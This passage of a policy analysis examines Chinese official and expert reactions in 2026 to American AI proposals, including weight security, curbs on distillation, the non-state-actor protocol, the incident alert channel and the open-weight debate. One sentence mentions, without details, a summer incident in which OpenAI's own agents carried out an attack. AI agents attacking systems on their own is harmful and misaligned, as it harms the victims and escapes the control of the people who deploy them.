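| Keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China | The commerce ministry accused Washington of seeking a monopoly on computing power, in its reply to the advisory | Global Times and Hu listed it as a way to contain China |
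| Stopping distillation | The commerce ministry defended the practice at length and threatened countermeasures | Global Times and Hu listed it, and Liu Wei saw an attempt to preserve the American lead |
| Protecting weights from theft | No mention in their published replies | Global Times and Hu listed it without saying how it would harm China |

Chip controls cost Chinese companies money and limit their computing power, whatever reason Washington gives for them. Chinese commentators would have attacked Amodei's essay just for requesting these controls, so their anger isn't evidence of how they would respond to weight security on its own. The commerce ministry's silence on weights isn't good evidence of approval either, because nobody had asked it about them and a government that other countries accuse of hacking has good reason to avoid the subject.

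Public replies also have audiences at home. The commerce ministry was showing Chinese AI companies that it would defend them, and Global Times sells papers to readers who like to see Americans rebuked. In private, officials may be less worried than these texts suggest, or more worried, since a government that feared it was falling badly behind would be unlikely to say so. The harsh statements of early September did not stop the two governments from holding talks on AI later that month.

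## Chinese reactions to proposals on non-state actors

The talks of September 2026 grew out of a summit in Beijing four months earlier. On May 14, during President Trump's visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two delegations would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful AI models. Anthropic's Mythos had exposed serious flaws in the software that banks and other companies use. American officials feared that criminals or terrorists might use Mythos to disrupt the financial system, according to Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

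### Two messages in one interview

In the same interview, Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead over China in AI. He thought the lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails, and doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead. He said the Americans would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI and then "roll those out to the world".

A Chinese official could agree with everything Bessent said about terrorists and still dislike the rest of his remarks. A protocol against criminals needs China as a partner, but China would have no part in writing values and practices it received from another country. *People's Daily* made much the same complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

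Bessent may have said that America was negotiating from strength mainly to answer American viewers who might wonder why the administration was discussing AI with a rival at all. If so, the remark reveals little about American aims, but it would still have made the protocol harder for Chinese leaders to defend at home.

Beijing's announcement was much vaguer than that of the American official, who had announced a protocol with a purpose. The Chinese government listed a dialogue on AI between the two governments among the results of the summit, but gave no date or purpose for it. The think tank CSIS noted in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that Washington had not yet issued a similar statement.

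Some Chinese scholars were pleased. Ten days after the summit, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) said the summit had helped put AI issues on a more pragmatic footing. By July, however, Chinese state media and commentators were saying that Washington wanted to talk because the Trump administration feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai, according to Asia Times (2026). This is the reverse of Bessent's explanation. Each side was telling its own public that the other wanted to talk because it was losing, and neither explanation involved terrorists.

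### From an alert system to a summit

On September 20 Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two governments warn each other about serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the discussion did not cover chip export controls and that Beijing had not said whether it would accept the proposal. Less than a week later, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for such incidents.

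Beijing was much less accommodating in 2024, when the Biden administration held the first official talks on AI with China in Geneva. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. In 2026 Beijing agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel even though the Americans had kept export controls off the agenda.

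One possible reason is that Chinese concern about extreme risks has grown. Singer points out that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has since built its own tests for such risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder found the lab's results similar to his company's. But Beijing may also want American chips less than before. CSIS reported that no Nvidia H200s, the best chips China could buy under licence, seemed to have arrived by May, because Chinese authorities were restricting purchases. Beijing would therefore have less to gain from demanding American chips at a meeting about safety.

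The US and Chinese governments published almost the same text on the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on a technology news site, quotes both versions. The White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", because President Trump dislikes the term AI, while the Chinese government used "AI". Both governments said the purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits, and neither mentioned terrorists, criminals or model weights.

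Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI dialogue seventh. The sixth item, on drugs, is much more specific. According to that item, police in the two countries had worked closely together on several cases and caught dozens of suspects. Beijing is clearly willing to announce joint work against criminals, and even to give numbers, but it did not describe the AI talks that way.

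On September 28 a foreign reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether the arrangement reflected American thinking more than Chinese. China had always favoured broad cooperation among many countries, including on ethical rules, while the Americans wanted something limited to safety and warnings. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not accept that China had changed its position. He said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Sputnik, a Russian state news agency.

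In another part of the answer, carried by Xinhua's Japanese service, Guo said that talking to Washington about AI was part of building a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability" between the two countries. That phrase came from the Beijing summit in May, and Chinese officials have used it on subjects ranging from tariffs to crisis communications. It gives Beijing a reason for the talks that doesn't depend on America's lead or a shared fear of terrorists. It also suits Beijing because it wants Washington to treat it as an equal.

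### What happened in November

The two governments had agreed to hold their next exchange on AI in November, but Chinese officials said little about it beforehand. On October 8 a Bloomberg reporter asked when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. The foreign ministry's Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to the business site Wallstreetcn.

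Bessent was more forthcoming. At a dinner in New York shortly before the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, he said he wanted the two countries to share methods for testing AI models and set up a direct channel for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Phoenix's report on the dinner (2026) says he also called for putting shared goals before competing interests. His tone had been very different in May. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke at the dinner, calling for cooperation and careful management of differences.

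The prospects for cooperation looked worse on November 16, when the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Asked that day about a declaration on AI that the United States had signed with nine other countries, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should divide countries by ideology or form closed, exclusive circles, according to the Chinese business site Yicai.

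Three days later the two presidents met in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination "to guard against security risks of artificial intelligence" and keep people in control of it. Trump mentioned "super intelligence", farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. But at the APEC meeting the same day he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

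Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in major military decisions, and insisted that this had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview, he said American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). Six months after his first interview, he still gave both reasons together, but the danger he named had shifted from terrorists towards Chinese technology.

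The military agreement is less new than Bessent suggested, because Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor the Reuters story describes a separate session of the AI dialogue. Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

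### How terrorists dropped out of the talks

| Meeting in 2026 | American account of the AI talks | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models | A dialogue between governments, with no date |
| New York, September 20 | A proposal to warn each other of serious incidents | A first dialogue on AI, held as part of trade consultations |
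| Washington, September 23–25 | A dialogue on "risks and benefits", and a channel for incidents | The same |
| Shenzhen, November 19 | An agreement to keep humans involved in major military decisions | A call to guard against security risks and keep AI under human control |

Non-state actors appear only in Bessent's account of the first meeting. The Americans left them out of the September text too, so a Chinese refusal to repeat an American phrase would not fully explain their absence.

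There are at least three possible explanations. China may have objected to the wording in private, as it did to a reference to interdiction during the Security Council's negotiations on Resolution 1540. American officials may have become more worried about other threats, since the most alarming incident of the summer was an attack by OpenAI's own agents, with no terrorist or criminal behind it. Or both sides may have preferred a vague text because agreeing to discuss "risks" is easier than agreeing on whose risks matter most.

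The non-state framing does have one diplomatic advantage, since it lets the two governments discuss hackers without discussing their own. After the May summit, Trump told reporters that he had raised cyberattacks with Xi, and that Xi had answered by talking about American attacks on China. "What they do, we do too," Trump said, as CSIS reported. A protocol on criminal gangs would avoid this argument at first, but the argument would return as soon as Washington reported an attack it blamed on hackers working for the Chinese state and Beijing called them criminals or denied that they were Chinese.

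The change of subject also makes weight security a smaller part of the talks. A government worried about terrorists has a clear reason to discuss how companies protect their weights, but one worried mainly about AI escaping human control will want to discuss how companies test and supervise their models. The talks have therefore produced very little evidence about how Beijing would respond to an American proposal to guard weights together.

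### What China's own documents cover

Chinese leaders were warning about terrorists long before Bessent's interview. In October 2023 Xi announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which calls on countries to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal gangs. Three documents from 2025 give more detail on what China wants done about misuse. They differ in authority, and they cover the theft of weights much less fully than dangerous uses of a model.

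The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, is the closest of the three to a regulator's view. Technical experts wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. They warned that extremists and terrorists could use AI to gain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and get around existing controls. This is the nonproliferation framing in almost the same words Americans use.

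In the first version of the framework, from 2024, the Cyberspace Administration's experts instead listed the theft of a model's parameters, or weights, as a technical risk that could infringe intellectual property and leak business secrets. They had theft by a competitor in mind, and did not connect it to the terrorists mentioned elsewhere in the document. The omission is understandable in a country whose leading companies give away many of their weights.

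The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which the Chinese government released in July 2025, is a diplomatic text addressed to other countries. It encourages cross-border open-source communities and calls for ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse. It does not treat the theft of weights as a separate problem, but it does call for emergency response and for sharing information about threats. The plan came out 14 months before Bessent proposed an alert system in Manhattan. The incident channel Beijing accepted was therefore close to its own published policy, and Beijing could agree to it without adopting an American view of its purpose.

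Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It is voluntary guidance for developers, not government policy, and its approach is close to that of the American companies. Developers test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and put it in one of three zones. They may release a model in the green zone normally. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and developers should stop developing or deploying a model in the red zone. Protecting the weights is one of the safeguards.

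Shanghai AI Laboratory then applied this system to leading models of the time. Its researchers found none in the red zone, but for biological and chemical dangers they could not rule out that most belonged in the yellow zone. Open release rules out controlled deployment, so Chinese companies that followed the framework strictly would have to show that a model was safe enough for the green zone before publishing its weights. In 2025 the researchers could not show this for most of the models they tested.

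### Why a rule on weights looks like a rule against China

Chinese policy directly supports open release. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a thriving open-source ecosystem in its plan for spreading AI through the economy. A rule against publishing dangerous models would conflict with this policy and hurt Chinese companies more than American ones.

A shortage of chips is part of the reason Chinese companies publish their weights. An American company with plenty of computing power can keep its weights secret and sell access to a model on its own servers. A Chinese company with too few chips would struggle to serve customers around the world this way, but if it publishes the weights, users can run the model on their own machines or pay a local data centre to do it. American export controls therefore give Chinese companies another reason to publish, and the restrictions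 of November 16 probably strengthened that reason by also making it harder to rent chips abroad.

An official in Beijing might well see these policies as a single plan, in which Washington first limits the chips that Chinese companies would need to sell closed models and then asks them to stop publishing open ones. Probably no one in Washington planned it this way, since the White House apparently left open-weight models out of its own review framework, but the effect on a Chinese company would be the same.

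Chinese experts also defend openness on safety grounds. In February 2025 Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, debated the point in Paris with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who led an international report on AI safety. According to the BBC, Fu said that open models let more people find and fix problems, and that the secrecy of the big American companies makes people nervous. Bengio answered that criminals could misuse open models too, but accepted that outsiders could check an open Chinese model for faults more easily than ChatGPT.

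Fu's argument works well for ordinary faults, since a researcher who finds a bug in an open chatbot can report it and the developer can publish a better version, but it is weak for the abilities that a nonproliferation rule would cover. If an open model helps people make pathogens, nobody can recall it.

A narrow rule would be easier for Beijing to accept than a general ban on powerful open models. Developers could agree to test for a few dangerous abilities, such as expert help with viruses, and withhold the weights only of models that have them. They might also remove the most dangerous biology from the training data, so that a model could be released openly without those abilities. Z.ai chose to delay a release by two weeks in August without Washington asking it to, and that was a much smaller sacrifice than never publishing a model.

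Open weights would also complicate the incident channel. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can see that a customer is planning an attack, and its government can pass on a warning, but a company that has published its weights usually finds out only when someone else traces an attack to its model. If American officials received few alerts from China, they might suspect it of hiding incidents when Chinese developers had not known about them.

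### Chinese experts who welcome talks, and those who suspect them

Some of China's leading computer scientists have publicly supported limits on AI misuse. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin joined Western scientists in proposing several "red lines" for AI. One was that no AI system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. This wording covers both terrorists and governments, so it doesn't single out China.

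International relations scholars such as Qi Haotian and Xiao Qian often support such proposals too, but they want Washington to cooperate on misuse without using the issue to restrict China further.

Those who suspect a trap think Washington will do that. Li Yuhua compared a joint slowdown to the Hongmen banquet, but the comparison applies just as well to proposals on misuse, because inspectors looking for models that help terrorists could also learn a great deal about a Chinese company's other work. Singer, who wants the talks to succeed, sees a similar danger on the American side. He advises both governments to share their testing methods without revealing any specialist knowledge of biology that could make an attack easier, or how they get models to disclose sensitive information.

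The commentators Asia Times reported on in July had also predicted that Washington would tighten its controls on Chinese AI whatever happened in the talks, and by November it had done so. This was easy to predict, since American governments had been tightening chip controls for years. But a Chinese scholar who had argued in the summer that talks would improve American behaviour would have found it harder to persuade colleagues after November 16.

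The two groups disagree about what Washington would do with China's help more than about whether terrorists are dangerous. Even Amodei's critics at Global Times accepted that AI is dangerous. A more convincing account of the terrorist threat would therefore win over few sceptics, but a promise about how inspectors could use what they learned might persuade many.

### How much the trade truce explains

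Beijing was fairly warm about AI talks in the second half of 2026, but it was also warm about many other things. The commerce ministry described the September session as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In the same round, the two sides discussed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, a trade council and an extension of their truce. Chinese officials who wanted lower tariffs therefore had a good reason to be agreeable about AI, regardless of their views on terrorists.

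The truce has also softened Washington's stance. According to CSIS, the Trump administration paused plans in December 2025 to punish China for hacking American phone companies because officials feared upsetting a trade deal. If Washington will overlook hacking for the sake of trade, Beijing can presumably agree to discuss a hypothetical terrorist threat for the same reason.

There is some evidence that Beijing's interest goes beyond trade. On November 6, Vice Premier He Lifeng told Bessent that China was seriously concerned about recent American trade restrictions, according to Xinhua. Ten days later Washington restricted chips further, yet Xi called for coordination on AI risks when he met Trump that week. He could have left AI out, or made the talks conditional on relief from the new controls, as China had tried to do in Geneva. But the tariff cuts were still unfinished, and Xi was due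 to see Trump again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, so he also had a reason to keep the meeting cordial.

Agreeing to talk also committed Beijing to little, since the incident channel doesn't oblige China to restrict any model, admit any inspector or accept the American account of the danger. By the reasoning of Kydd's game, China would have joined such talks just as readily if it only wanted to learn about American models and delay new sanctions as it would if it feared terrorists. A decision to keep a dangerous model closed at a Chinese company's expense would be much stronger evidence of that fear.

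If the trade truce failed, China's response would help show whether it cooperates out of concern about non-state actors or to smooth trade talks. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who cite the chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington as reasons the truce might fail. If Chinese officials kept answering alerts and exchanging test methods while the two countries were raising tariffs again, it would be hard to explain their cooperation as a favour to trade negotiators. If they stopped, that would be weaker evidence that trade had been the motive, because governments often cut off useful contacts to show anger. China suspended military and climate talks with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, although it had not lost interest in avoiding a war or in the climate.
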